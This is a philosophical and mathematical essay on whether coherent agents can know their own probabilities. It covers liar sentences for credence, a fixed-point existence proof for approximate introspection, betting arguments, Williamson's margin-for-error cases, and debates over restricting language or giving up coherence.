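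It also follows that the agent cannot concentrate its beliefs on a few models. One of the draft's authors guessed that no single model could have positive weight, and a reader sketched a proof. Let S be any sentence with positive probability s, and let p be a rational number between s/3 and 2s/3. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K equivalent to "S, and P('K') < p".

If P(K) were below p, the agent would be certain of the second half of K, so P(K) would equal s, which is above p. If P(K) were above p, the agent would be certain that the second half is false, so P(K) would be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so P(K) = p. K therefore splits the models of S into two groups, with weights p and s − p, each less than two-thirds of the original weight. Other liar sentences split each of these groups again in the same way. After 20 splits, the group containing any given model has weight below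 0.0004, and further splits make this as small as we like, so the model itself must have weight 0. Three models are therefore never enough, whatever weights the toy agent's table gives them.

### Stable values for a single sentence

So far we have assumed that some agent satisfies the principle and asked what it would believe, but such an agent may not exist. The principle constrains the probability of every sentence in the language. Because many sentences refer to the probabilities of others, satisfying one constraint could make it impossible to satisfy another.

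Let G be the 30% sentence, and suppose an agent is certain of every interval claim that would be true if its probability for G were x. To be coherent, it must then give G probability 1 if x is below 0.3 and 0 if x is above 0.3. If x is exactly 0.3, the agent is certain only that P('G') is very close to 0.3. It can split its weight in any proportion between models where P('G') is slightly below 0.3 and models where it isn't, so it can coherently give G any probability from 0 to 1.

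We can plot these answers on a graph, with x on the horizontal axis and the permitted probabilities for G on the vertical axis. The graph is a horizontal line at height 1 up to x = 0.3, a vertical line from 1 down to 0 at x = 0.3, and a horizontal line at height 0 after that. Approximate introspection requires a probability for G that is permitted when x equals that probability, so the graph must meet the diagonal line from (0,0) to (1,1). The only point where it does is (0.3, 0.3), on the vertical line.

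If the agent had to be certain of the exact value instead, then at x = 0.3 it would be certain that G is false and give it probability 0. The vertical drop would shrink to a single point at the bottom. The diagonal would then pass through the gap between the two horizontal lines without touching the graph, which shows the contradiction from the last section.

A truth-teller is a sentence that the agent makes true by believing it. Let H be equivalent to P('H') > 0.5. The horizontal lines now swap places, so the graph is at height 0 when x is below 0.5 and at height 1 when x is above 0.5, with a vertical line joining them. It meets the diagonal in three places.

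| Sentence | Permitted if x is below the threshold | Permitted if x equals the threshold | Permitted if x is above the threshold | Stable values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar: G ↔ P('G') < 0.3 | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Truth-teller: H ↔ P('H') > 0.5 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

An agent that gives H probability 0 is certain that this probability is below 0.5, and hence that H is false, which is consistent with giving H probability 0. An agent that gives H probability 1 is consistent in the same way. An agent that gives H probability 0.5 puts half its weight on models where P('H') is slightly above 0.5 and half on models where it is not.

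*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a blog post on the draft, points out that the extreme values seem to attract the agent's probability for a truth-teller, whereas they repel its probability for a liar. The post also contrasts truth-tellers with sentences equivalent to their own provability, which Löb's theorem shows are provable in ordinary logic. It tries to prove a similar theorem for probability, which might have settled the value of H, but the attempt fails.

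### The existence proof

The general proof finds a point where a graph meets a diagonal, but for every sentence at once. The *Walkthrough* outlines the draft's argument, and the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* fill in several details.

We can list all the sentences of the enlarged language as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. An assignment of probabilities is then an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, which we can think of as a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. The proof needs three facts about A.

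- A is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a model. Putting all the weight on this model gives each sentence probability 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false.
- A is convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. If one assignment comes from one way of weighting the models and another assignment from a second way, then averaging the two weightings produces the average of the assignments.
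- A is compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to another member. Infinitely many members of the sequence must give φ₁ a value in the same half of the interval from 0 to 1, and infinitely many of those must agree on the same quarter, and so on. Doing this for all the sentences in turn produces a subsequence with a limit. The limit is coherent because each rule of coherence is an equation that involves only a few sentences, and an equation that holds all along a sequence also holds in the limit.

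Next, for each assignment P in A, collect every sentence a < P('φ') < b for which a < P(φ) < b holds. These are the true interval claims about P. Let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to all of them. The claims are true of P but may be false of the assignments in f(P). We want a P that is in f(P), because it gives probability 1 to the true interval claims about itself, which is approximate introspection.

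We first show that f(P) is never empty. Any finite batch of claims in P's collection places finitely many values of inner P in intervals that each contain a rational number. Since T's axioms never mention inner P, we can take any model of T and reinterpret inner P to have suitable rational values at those sentences, which makes the batch true in that model. By the compactness theorem, a theory has a model if every finite part of it does, so the entire collection is true in some model of T. An agent that puts all its probability on that model is in f(P).

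This agent's probabilities are usually quite different from P's. It gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, yet it is certain that its probabilities are P's. So it is easy to find an agent that is certain of the true facts about P, but hard to find one whose probabilities are also P's. The set f(P) is also convex, because if two assignments are certain of a claim, so is their average.

The last requirement is that f has a closed graph. Suppose a sequence of assignments Pₙ converges to P and another sequence Qₙ converges to Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ). We need to show that Q is in f(P). Take any sentence φ and any numbers a and b with a < P(φ) < b. Because these inequalities are strict and Pₙ(φ) converges to P(φ), we also have a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n. For those n, Qₙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that a < P('φ') < b, so the limit Q does too.

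This step would fail with non-strict inequalities, because P(φ) could equal 0.3 while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly above 0.3. The claim that the probability is at most 0.3 would then be true of P but of none of the Pₙ, so none of the Qₙ would have to assign it probability 1. For the 30% sentence, the graph is closed if it includes the vertical drop.

The last step uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a set is non-empty, convex and compact, and a function assigns each of its points a non-empty convex subset of the set. If the function has a closed graph, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. Applied to A and f, the theorem gives an assignment P in f(P). This P is coherent, accepts T and satisfies approximate introspection.

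A reader of the draft noticed that the original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces. A has infinitely many dimensions, so the proof needs the infinite-dimensional extension by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg.

### Limits of the result

The proof doesn't show which assignment is the fixed point or how to find one. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges this, and says the work would need a version that can be computed and a worked example of an agent using it before it could count as a solution to its motivating problem about successors.

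One reader concluded that the argument doesn't need the axiom of choice, which mathematicians often regard as a sign of a non-constructive proof. But the argument still doesn't give a way to calculate the probabilities. Even without introspection, no program can compute a coherent assignment. One of the authors notes that no program can give a value above 1/2 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and a value below 1/2 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a later paper by Sam Eisenstat and a co-author, shows that a program can approach some assignments with approximate introspection by revising its guesses forever.

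The solution is also not unique. The graph for H allows three values, but it covers only one sentence, so it doesn't show whether each value fits into an assignment for the whole language. We can show that 0 does by repeating the existence proof on a smaller set, the members of A that give H probability 0. This set is still non-empty, convex and compact. If P is in it, then the true interval claims about P include the claim that P('H') is below 0.5, so every member of f(P) gives H probability 0 and is therefore in the set too. Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point with P(H) = 0. The same argument gives one with P(H) = 1.

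For P(H) = 0.5, we keep only assignments that give H exactly 0.5, both as choices of P and as members of f(P). Some members of f(P) always remain, because the interval claims about P do not settle whether P('H') is above 0.5, so an agent can divide its probability equally between the two possibilities.

An agent has much more freedom with ordinary undecided sentences. If T can neither prove nor refute φ, and φ does not mention inner P, then for any number from 0 to 1 there is an agent with approximate introspection that gives φ that probability. The proof is the same as before, except that the probability of φ is fixed in advance. This works because the agent can accept the interval claims it has to accept both in models where φ is true and in models where φ is false. So the principle ensures that an agent approximately knows its own probabilities, but it doesn't determine what probability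 the agent gives to the consistency of arithmetic.

Finally, the draft assumes that T's axioms do not mention inner P. This restricts the schemas that generate infinitely many axioms in both Peano arithmetic and ZFC. The induction schema, for instance, has one axiom for each formula, which says that if 0 has the property the formula expresses, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all natural numbers have it. If the formulas cannot mention inner P, an agent can't use induction to reason about its own probabilities. A reader raised the same problem for ZFC, where the schema for forming sets from formulas would not apply to conditions about probability, and warned that this could leave subtle gaps in applications.

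The reader proposed allowing any T that is consistent with the interval claims of every coherent assignment. One author at first thought such axioms would be hard to accommodate, but then agreed that the change looked as if it would work. It seems to work because the existence proof uses the restriction on T only to show that A and f(P) are not empty. To satisfy any finite set of interval claims, inner P needs suitable rational values at only finitely many sentences and can be 0 elsewhere. Such a function can be defined in arithmetic without mentioning inner P, so in that model, induction for formulas that mention inner P reduces to induction for formulas that don't. The same reasoning applies to ZFC.

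Axioms that fix particular probabilities can make approximate introspection impossible. For example, if T included the axiom P('1+1=2') = 0.2, no coherent agent that accepted T could satisfy approximate introspection.

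## Is approximate self-knowledge a reasonable thing to ask of a rational agent?

An agent with approximate introspection is never wrong about its own probabilities by more than an infinitesimal. The existence proof shows that such agents are possible, but not whether a rational agent has to be one. We could ask for more, on the grounds that a rational agent must know exactly what it believes, or for less, because people are often badly wrong about their own beliefs without seeming irrational.

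It is easy to confuse three claims about exact self-knowledge, which rest on different arguments:

- **It is logically impossible.** The liar derivation shows this for any coherent agent that can express claims about its own probabilities, however powerful the agent is.
- **It is unrealistic for limited minds.** The evidence for this is the finite precision of measurement, computation and introspection, none of which would restrict an unlimited mind.
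- **Rationality does not require it.** To show this, one has to answer the arguments that an agent without self-knowledge is irrational.

If rationality can't require the impossible, it doesn't require an agent to know its exact probability for every sentence, because the liar derivation shows that this is impossible. But the derivation doesn't rule out an agent knowing that its probability for rain is exactly 0.7, because T's axioms allow inner P to take the value 0.7 at that sentence in every model. A requirement also doesn't lapse just because nobody can meet it in practice. The laws of probability require a person to believe every theorem of arithmetic, even though no one does.

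### Small errors and small losses

In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a co-author of the draft regretted that the agent can't make exact statements about its probabilities, but thought the limitation modest. When writing code, the co-author explained, "I never count on exact comparisons of floats anyway". Computers store most fractions as floats, or floating-point numbers, which are rounded. In many programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so an equality test fails. Programmers instead check that the two numbers differ by less than some tolerance.

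The same limitation affects anyone who measures an agent's beliefs from outside. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a brain scanner that measures a person's degree of belief, and a claim that is true if the scanner finds her less than 80% confident of it. Her confidence should end up so close to 80% that she can't tell whether the reading will be below 80%, and she should think there is about an 80% chance that it will be.

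These comparisons make both exact and approximate introspection look unrealistic. An agent that knew its probabilities to 16 decimal places would still violate the approximate principle, because it would be unsure about some intervals narrower than its rounding error. The principle tolerates only infinitesimal errors, and no real measuring device is that accurate.

A better defence of approximation is that small errors lead to small expected losses. Suppose an agent's probability for rain is 0.70, but it thinks the figure is 0.71. It therefore pays 71 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains. At the agent's actual probability, the ticket is worth 70 cents, so the expected loss is one cent. If the error were 0.00001, the expected loss would be a thousandth of a cent on this ticket, or ten dollars on one that returns a million dollars.

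That is the worst case, in which the seller knows about the error and chooses the price to exploit it. If the seller picks a price at random between zero and a dollar, the agent makes a mistake only when the price falls between 70 and 71 cents. This happens one time in a hundred, and each mistake costs half a cent on average, so the expected loss per offer is 0.005 cents. An error a tenth as large would cost a hundredth as much. If the error is infinitesimal, the expected loss is less than a cent at any ordinary stake.

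Bets about the agent's own probabilities are different because an infinitesimal error about them can lose the agent its whole stake. Recall the sentence G, which is equivalent to P('G') < 1. An agent with approximate introspection gives G probability 1 but is certain that it gives G less than that. It would pay a full dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if its probability for G is below 1. The ticket is worthless, although no instrument of finite precision could settle the bet. Some philosophers have used bets of this kind to argue that a rational agent must know its own probabilities exactly.

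### Betting on one's own beliefs

In *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, Roush (2016) sets out two such arguments and rejects both. The simpler one comes from Soshichi Uchii (1973), who argues that a bookie can profit from an agent that fails to know its own probabilities, whether the agent is unsure of a true claim about them or certain of a false one.

Suppose the agent's probability for rain is 0.7, but it is only 90% sure of this. It will accept 90 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if its probability for rain is 0.7. A bookie buys the ticket from the agent and collects the dollar, so the agent loses 10 cents. If the agent is instead certain that its probability is 0.6 when it is still 0.7, it will pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if its probability is 0.6, and it will lose the dollar. In both cases the agent loses whether or not it rains. According to this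 argument, the losses are therefore guaranteed, and an agent without exact self-knowledge is irrational in the same way as one that violates the laws of probability.

Roush replies that the agent loses because it lacks knowledge, and compares it to someone betting on a coin that has already landed but is still covered. If the coin shows heads and the agent is 90% sure of heads, the same bookie can take 10 cents from it, but nobody would call the agent irrational. A sure-loss argument requires bets that lose in every possibility, but the agent would have won if the coin had shown tails. Similarly, for all the agent knows, its probability for rain is not 0.7, in which case it would have kept the 90 cents.

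Defenders of Uchii's argument can point out that when we test for sure loss, we normally consider only possibilities in which the agent has its actual probabilities, because these fix the prices it will accept. But as Roush notes, the agent's probability for rain fixes only the price of a ticket on rain. The price of a ticket on the claim "my probability for rain is 0.7" depends on the agent's 90% confidence in that claim, so we should hold that confidence fixed. If we also hold the 0.7 fixed, we treat an ordinary fact about the agent as a necessary truth, and anyone who bets against a necessary truth is sure to lose.

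The 2013 draft's definition of coherence supports this reply, since it allows an agent to be badly wrong about its own probabilities. If the agent trades a finite number of tickets at its own probabilities, its average gain across its models is zero, so it can't lose in all of them.

### Bets on rain and on one's belief in rain

The other argument combines bets on rain with bets about the agent's probability for rain. It tries to establish the deference rule, which Roush calls Self-Respect:

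P(H | P(H) = x) = x

If an agent follows this rule and is certain that its probability for rain is 0.6, then its probability for rain must be 0.6. A betting argument for the rule would therefore show that a rational agent is never certain of a falsehood about its own probabilities. It would not show that the agent must be certain what those probabilities are, since an agent can be unsure of them and still follow the rule.

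Suppose an agent violates the rule. It gives probability 0.5 to the claim that its probability for rain is 0.6, but on the assumption that this claim is true, it thinks rain is 70% likely. The bookie offers three bets:

1. The agent pays 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, with a full refund if its probability for rain is not 0.6.
2. If its probability for rain is 0.6, the agent sells the bookie a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, for 60 cents.
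3. The agent pays 2.5 cents for a ticket that pays 5 cents if its probability for rain is 0.6.

| Agent's gain in cents | Probability is 0.6, rain | Probability is 0.6, no rain | Probability is not 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket with refund | +30 | −70 | 0 |
| Ticket sold to the bookie | −40 | +60 | Not sold |
| Ticket on the agent's own probability | +2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −7.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |

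The agent loses in every column, and each loss is proportional to the gap between 0.6 and 0.7. If the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the agent would lose at most 0.075 cents. So even if the argument succeeds, an agent that violates the rule slightly loses little money when the stakes are fixed.

Roush answers by proposing a different bridge principle, a rule that connects beliefs about the world to beliefs about those beliefs. She calls it No Gratuitous Interference:

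P(H | P(H) = x) = P(H)

The idea is that merely having some degree of belief in rain is no evidence about the weather, so assuming that I have it shouldn't change my probability for rain. An agent can follow this rule and obey the laws of probability while giving rain a probability of 0.7 and being certain that it gives rain 0.6.

The bookie's scheme works only if the agent buys at 70 cents and sells at 60. If the agent's probability for rain is really 0.7, the first ticket is refundable and the agent never sells the second. If it is really 0.6, the new rule also sets the price of the refundable ticket at 60 cents. So an agent that follows the rule never trades at both prices, however wrong it is about its own probabilities.

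A defender of the betting argument could object that Roush has changed what she holds fixed. Against Uchii, she kept the price of the disputed ticket the same in every possibility, but she lets the price of the refundable ticket vary with the agent's probability for rain. If that price is also fixed, the ticket still costs 70 cents in the possibility where the agent's probability for rain is 0.6, and the loss returns. I think the objection shows that "sure loss" has no single obvious meaning here, but it doesn't help the bookie much. To collect the 7.5 cents, he needs an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and will pay 70 cents for the refundable ticket, and no agent that follows the rule does both.

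The rule applies only when the agent has no beliefs about other probabilities that would make its own degree of belief relevant to H. This excludes cases like that of a forecaster who knows how often it rains when she is 70% confident, because her confidence is evidence about the weather. It also excludes liar sentences, whose truth depends directly on the agent's probability for them. The reply therefore concerns what rationality requires for ordinary sentences and does not remove the logical impossibility.

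Roush defends gross ignorance of one's own beliefs as well as imprecision about them. Following Frank Ramsey, she treats a degree of belief as a disposition to act, such as a willingness to bet at certain odds, and people can easily be wrong about their dispositions. She cites experiments on implicit bias, in which people favour some résumés over others that differ only in the racial association of the applicant's name. Many of these people would sincerely deny being biased.

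Being unsure what one believes can even be useful. An employer who is certain that she is unbiased has no reason to take precautions, while one who is unsure might hide the names on applications. In Roush's illustration, the certain employer's total payoff is 4 if she is unbiased and −3 if she is biased, while the unsure employer's is 1 if she is unbiased and 3 if she is biased. Given these payoffs, which are arbitrary, a cautious person could reasonably prefer not to be certain.

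### Self-knowledge and self-doubt

Some reasons to want self-knowledge don't involve bookies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that people can't usefully correct their beliefs without a fairly good idea of what those beliefs are. It also reports David Christensen's observation that the closer a coherent agent comes to perfect self-knowledge, the more nearly it satisfies the deference rule. On this view, an agent benefits from partial self-knowledge and so has a reason to seek it even if coherence doesn't require it.

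But good self-knowledge also makes self-doubt harder to express. Suppose a doctor is 99.5% sure that her patient has an embolism, and a colleague reminds her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She might want to say that there is a 5% chance that she is more than 99% sure of the diagnosis and wrong. If she has approximate introspection, she can't coherently say this. Her probability for the diagnosis is above 0.99, so she is certain that it is above 0.99. She must therefore give "I am more than 99% sure and wrong" the same probability as "I am wrong", which is 0.5%.

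The doctor could lower her confidence in the diagnosis to 90%. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what her reason would be, since she could never assign substantial probability to her own unreliability. Moving from exact to approximate introspection doesn't remove this problem. A doctor who was less sure of her own confidence could express doubt about her reliability.

### Margins for error

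Timothy Williamson's argument against automatic knowledge of one's own states, applied to degrees of belief, suggests that even approximate self-knowledge is too much to ask of minds like ours. Suppose an agent's confidence in φ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in steps too small for it to notice, and that whenever its confidence is above 0.5, it knows this. Knowledge requires a margin for error, so nobody knows something that is false in a case they can't tell apart from their own. If the agent knows at one step that its confidence is above 0.5, its confidence is therefore still above 0.5 at the next step. By assumption it knows this too, so the same is true one step later, and so on down to 0.1. But 0.1 is not above 0.5, so at some step the agent's confidence must be above 0.5 without the agent knowing it.

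At that step the agent violates approximate as well as exact introspection. Its confidence is strictly between 0.5 and 1, and approximate introspection requires the agent to be certain of this, however close to 0.5 its confidence is.

Williamson (2013) shows in *Very Improbable Knowing* how severe such failures can be. In an older kind of example, a nervous student answers history questions correctly but thinks he is guessing, because he has forgotten the lessons in which he learned the answers. Some philosophers deny that the student knows the answers, so Williamson uses a case that depends only on limited eyesight.

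Imagine a clock with one hand and an unmarked face. The hand can stop at any of twelve positions, and you can place it only to within one position. It is at 3, so the most you know is that it is at 2, 3 or 4. Let p be the claim that it is at one of these three positions. Williamson identifies your evidence with what you know and treats all positions as equally likely beforehand. A claim's probability on your evidence is then the proportion of the positions you can't rule out that make it true.

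| Where the hand might be, for all you know | What you would know if it were there | Would you know p? | Probability of p on your evidence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | It is at 1, 2 or 3 | No | 2/3 |
| 3 (actual position) | It is at 2, 3 or 4 | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | It is at 3, 4 or 5 | No | 2/3 |

You know p, and p has probability 1 on your evidence. But you would know p only if the hand were at exactly 3, so the probability on your evidence that you know p is 1/3. Approximate introspection would require you to be certain that the probability of p is above 0.9, but that also has a probability of only 1/3. The deference rule fails too. Given that the probability of p is 2/3, the hand must be at 2 or 4, and p is true in both cases, so its conditional probability is 1, not the 2/3 that the rule requires.

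The failure becomes worse if the hand has more positions and your eyesight stays the same. With a margin of h positions on either side, you can't rule out 2h + 1 positions, and you would know that the hand is in one of them only if it were in the middle one. On a sixty-position clock with a margin of 5, the probability on your evidence that you know this claim is 1/11. With 3,600 positions, the margin becomes 300 and the probability falls to 1/601, so you know the claim even though your evidence makes it more than 99.8% likely that you don't. You are also badly wrong about how probable the claim is. On the 3,600-position clock, your evidence gives only about a 20% chance that the claim is more than 90% likely, though its probability is 1.

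Stricter standards for knowledge don't avoid the result. Williamson notes that they only widen the margin, which makes it less likely that you know, unless the standards are so strict that you learn nothing by looking. Being unsure how wide your margin is doesn't help either. He argues that if the margin is as likely to be wider than you think as narrower, the probability that you know is still at most 1/2.

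In *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019) find a different fault in the model. Suppose the hand on the sixty-position clock, with its margin of 5, is at 20. For all you know, it is at 15, in which case you could rule out every position above 20, or at 25, in which case you could rule out every position below 20. So 20 is the only position you know you can't rule out. But when you look at a distant clock, you can surely know that you can't rule out 19 either.

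They repair the model by letting your margin widen as the hand moves away from the position you see best. If that position is 20, you know that the hand is between 15 and 25 when it is at 20, but only between 14 and 26 when it is at 21, and between 10 and 30 when it is at 25. You can now know that you can't rule out 19 or 20, because both are in all of these ranges.

But the repair doesn't restore self-knowledge. When the hand is at 20, for all you know it is at 21, where you wouldn't know that it is between 15 and 25. If we add Williamson's probabilities to the repaired model, the chance that you know the hand is in that range is still 1/11. The chance that this claim has a probability above 0.9 is also 1/11, because its probability would be at most 11/13 at each of the other ten positions you can't rule out.

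But we might know our own beliefs better than we know the position of a clock's hand, which is outside the mind. In one version of Williamson's model, you know exactly where the hand seems to be and exactly what you believe about it, and improbable knowing still occurs. So the clock example shows that you can be wrong about how strongly your evidence supports a claim, but it doesn't by itself show that you can be wrong about your degree of belief. That conclusion requires introspection to have a margin for error too. Williamson thinks it does, and finds the time on an imagined clock at least as hard to tell as the time on a real one.

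These limits come from poor discrimination, and a better instrument could remove them. Suppose the clock face is painted in four coloured quarters, and you can see perfectly which colour the hand is on but nothing else about its position. You then know the same things wherever the hand is within a quarter, so you know exactly what you know and how probable your evidence makes every claim about the hand. Williamson proves that in finite models where every position has positive prior probability, the deference rule holds exactly when the possibilities divide into separate groups like this. Better eyesight or introspection would not remove the liar problem, however, because its derivation does not assume that the agent has trouble telling similar cases apart.

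A self-knowledge principle for limited reasoners has to allow errors of a definite size. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves such a principle for logical inductors, which are computable sequences of belief states that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit for unlimited gain at bounded risk. If an inductor's probability for a sentence is inside an interval and more than a small tolerance from either endpoint, the inductor is nearly certain that the probability is inside. If the probability is outside the interval by more than the tolerance, the inductor is nearly certain that it is outside. The theorem covers sequences of sentences and intervals that are simple enough to generate, and both the tolerance and the remaining uncertainty shrink towards zero as the inductor keeps computing. The theorem guarantees nothing when the probability is within the tolerance of an endpoint.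 This exception is relevant to the 30% liar. For each stage of the computation, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to the claim that the inductor's probability for it at that stage is below 0.3. The inductor's probabilities for these sentences converge on 0.3, the endpoint of the interval the sentences describe.

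## Could something other than exactness be given up?

The liar derivation shows that exact introspection conflicts with the other premises, but not that it is the premise to reject. An agent that can read its own credences perfectly seems to have a useful ability. In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie (2011) sees no principled reason to call such an agent impossible or irrational.

Caie first shows that a small error is enough to remove the problem. Suppose a sentence is equivalent to the claim that the agent's credence in it is at most 0.9. Suppose also that the agent is certain of its credence only to within 0.05 and spreads its confidence evenly over that range. The laws of probability then allow exactly one credence in the sentence, 9.5/11, or about 0.86. The range runs from about 0.81 to 0.91, and about 14% of it lies above 0.9, which matches the agent's credence that the sentence is false.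 With a margin of 0.005, the credence would be about 0.896. As the margin approaches zero, the credence approaches 0.9, the value that approximate introspection requires.

So agents with slightly blurred self-knowledge avoid the paradox. Caie objects that this doesn't help an agent whose self-knowledge is perfect. He also finds it implausible that such an agent must break some rule of rationality through no fault of its own, because he argues that it makes sense to criticise an agent for its beliefs only if it could have had other beliefs that were beyond criticism. The alternatives are to restrict the agent's language, to relax the laws of probability, or to deny that the agent has a single settled probability for the liar sentence.

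### Restricting the language

Game theorists have worked with perfectly self-aware agents since the 1960s. John Harsanyi introduced type spaces to model games in which the players lack information about each other. A type space is a set of possible states. At each state, each player has a probability measure over the states, which represents what the player believes there. In a Harsanyi type space, every player is also certain, at every state, of their own measure there.

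*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) gives a small example. An urn contains equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and the agent learns that the ball just drawn is not yellow. Two states remain, blue and red, and in each the agent gives both states probability 1/2. The claim "the probability of blue is 1/2" is true in both states, so the agent is certain of it. Any claim about the agent's probabilities is true in both states or in neither, because those probabilities are the same in both. The agent therefore gives such a claim probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, which is exact introspection.

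There is no room in this model for the 30% liar. The liar would have to be true at exactly those states where its probability is below 0.3, and we can try every possibility:

| States where the liar is supposed to be true | Its probability | States where that probability is below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Both |
| Blue only | 1/2 | Neither |
| Red only | 1/2 | Neither |
| Both | 1 | Neither |

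The left and right columns never match when the agent has self-knowledge, but they can match in a type space without it. If the agent at each of two states is certain that it is at the other, the liar can be true at one state and false at the other. The agent then gives the liar probability 0 at the state where it is true and probability 1 at the state where it is false.

The languages that logicians use for type spaces keep the liar out by their grammar. Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, treats "the agent's degree of belief is at least r" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence to make a longer one, just as "not" does. Every sentence is built up from shorter ones, so no sentence can be about its own probability. Zhou adds two axioms of introspection to a basic logic of probability:

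- If the agent believes φ to degree at least r, it is certain that it does.
- If the agent does not believe φ to degree at least r, it is certain that it does not.

The resulting system is consistent, and Zhou proves that its theorems include every sentence of the language that holds at all states of all Harsanyi type spaces. The system also excludes infinitesimal errors, because one of its rules lets us infer that an agent's degree of belief in φ is at least r if it is at least s for every rational s below r. An agent with approximate introspection violates this pattern, since it can be certain that its probability for a sentence exceeds every 1 − 1/n and yet is less than 1.

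Zhou's results also show that exact self-knowledge adds little to a single agent's beliefs. If the language has finitely many basic sentences and probability thresholds, one agent's beliefs about the basic facts determine its beliefs about its own beliefs, so there are only finitely many complete descriptions of its state of mind. With two agents, there are as many descriptions as there are real numbers, because each agent can be uncertain about the other's beliefs at every level.

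The restriction makes the language less expressive. Campbell-Moore points out that an operator language can't express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", because "some" ranges over all sentences and operators attach only to particular ones. It also can't state in a single sentence that all tautologies have probability 1. Campbell-Moore argues that adding quantifiers over propositions soon gives the language the equivalent of a truth predicate, and self-reference returns. The problem with a hierarchy of languages, each describing the probabilities of those below, is that it would split one person's degrees of belief into a separate notion for each level.

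Self-reference can also be accidental. In one of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate called Smith announces that he has low credence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day. Smith doesn't know that he is about to win, and that his remark therefore applies to itself. The remark's grammar doesn't distinguish it from harmless ones, so a language that excludes it must also exclude many of those.

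Even in an operator language, contradictions can arise if a device reads the agent's beliefs. Suppose the brain scanner that Garrabrant and colleagues imagined is wired to a lamp, which lights if and only if the agent's credence that it will light is below 0.3. "The lamp will light" is an ordinary sentence about a lamp, but it behaves exactly like the liar. Campbell-Moore makes this point with the example of Alice, whose promotion depends on her credence that she will get it. Adding the boss's policy to an operator language as an axiom produces the same contradictions. The table above shows that the urn model can't accommodate the lamp, and no Harsanyi type space can if the wiring holds at all of its states.

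Egan and Elga would say that a rational agent never comes to believe that the lamp is wired in this way. Caie calls this "ostrich rationality", because the agent may have excellent evidence about the wiring, such as reports from trustworthy informants, and would have to ignore it. So restricting the language makes exact introspection consistent for ordinary subject matter, but a theory of rational belief still needs to cover what the agent should think about the lamp.

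### Giving up coherence

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Caie argued that we may need to give up the laws of probability. One standard defence of those laws appeals to accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth or 0 for a falsehood, and we can measure its inaccuracy by the squared distance. For any incoherent set of credences, there is then a coherent set with a smaller total inaccuracy, whatever the facts turn out to be.

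But for the 30% liar G, whether G is true depends on the agent's credences. According to Campbell-Moore, Caie proposes that an agent should consider only how inaccurate its credences would be in the worlds that could be actual if it adopted them. We can test this on an agent choosing its credences in G and in not-G.

| Credence in G | Credence in not-G | Penalty if G is true | Penalty if G is false | Penalty if the agent adopts these credences |
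|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.445 | 0.045 | 1.445 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The credences in the top row are incoherent, since they sum to 1.3. The coherent pair below them has a smaller penalty whether G is true or false, so by the standard argument the agent should switch. But switching lowers its credence in G to 0.15, which makes G true and raises the penalty from 0.09 to 1.445. The best coherent choice is 0.3 and 0.7, the same values that approximate introspection gives. Its penalty is 0.18, twice that of the incoherent pair, so by Caie's standard the agent should be incoherent.

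Some theories of evidence loosen the laws of probability by letting an agent's credences in a claim and its negation sum to less than 1, so that it can withhold belief from both. Caie had already noted that the paradox survives this change, because the derivation only needs the two credences not to sum to more than 1. The credences in the top row violate even this weaker requirement, since they sum to more than 1.

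Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and developed the reply in her thesis. She shows that his standard has much stranger consequences than incoherence. In some cases it requires an agent to have negative credences, or to give logically equivalent sentences different credences. Its recommendations depend on how inaccuracy is measured, and they differ from those of a similarly modified betting argument. It can also require an agent to be wrong about its own credences, so giving up coherence to save exact introspection could mean losing both.

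The standard can also fail to recommend anything. If we raise the liar's threshold to 0.9, any credence below 0.9 makes the liar true, so the agent can always reduce its penalty by moving a little closer to 0.9. But if it reaches 0.9, the liar becomes false and the penalty jumps. Caie's *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* (2018) later challenged theories of this general kind. According to the chapter's summary on PhilPeople, it argues that maximising expected epistemic value often makes every credence rational, or none, or gives no verdict, partly because an agent's credences often leave out how the facts depend on what it believes.

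Campbell-Moore's own suggestion is that an agent should judge possible credences by how accurate they look from its current point of view. If its credence in G is 0.3, it estimates the penalty for a credence of x as

0.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x²

which is smallest when x = 0.3. An agent with approximate introspection is therefore content with the credence it has. An agent that could read off its credence exactly would not be, since no credence in G is stable once the agent knows it.

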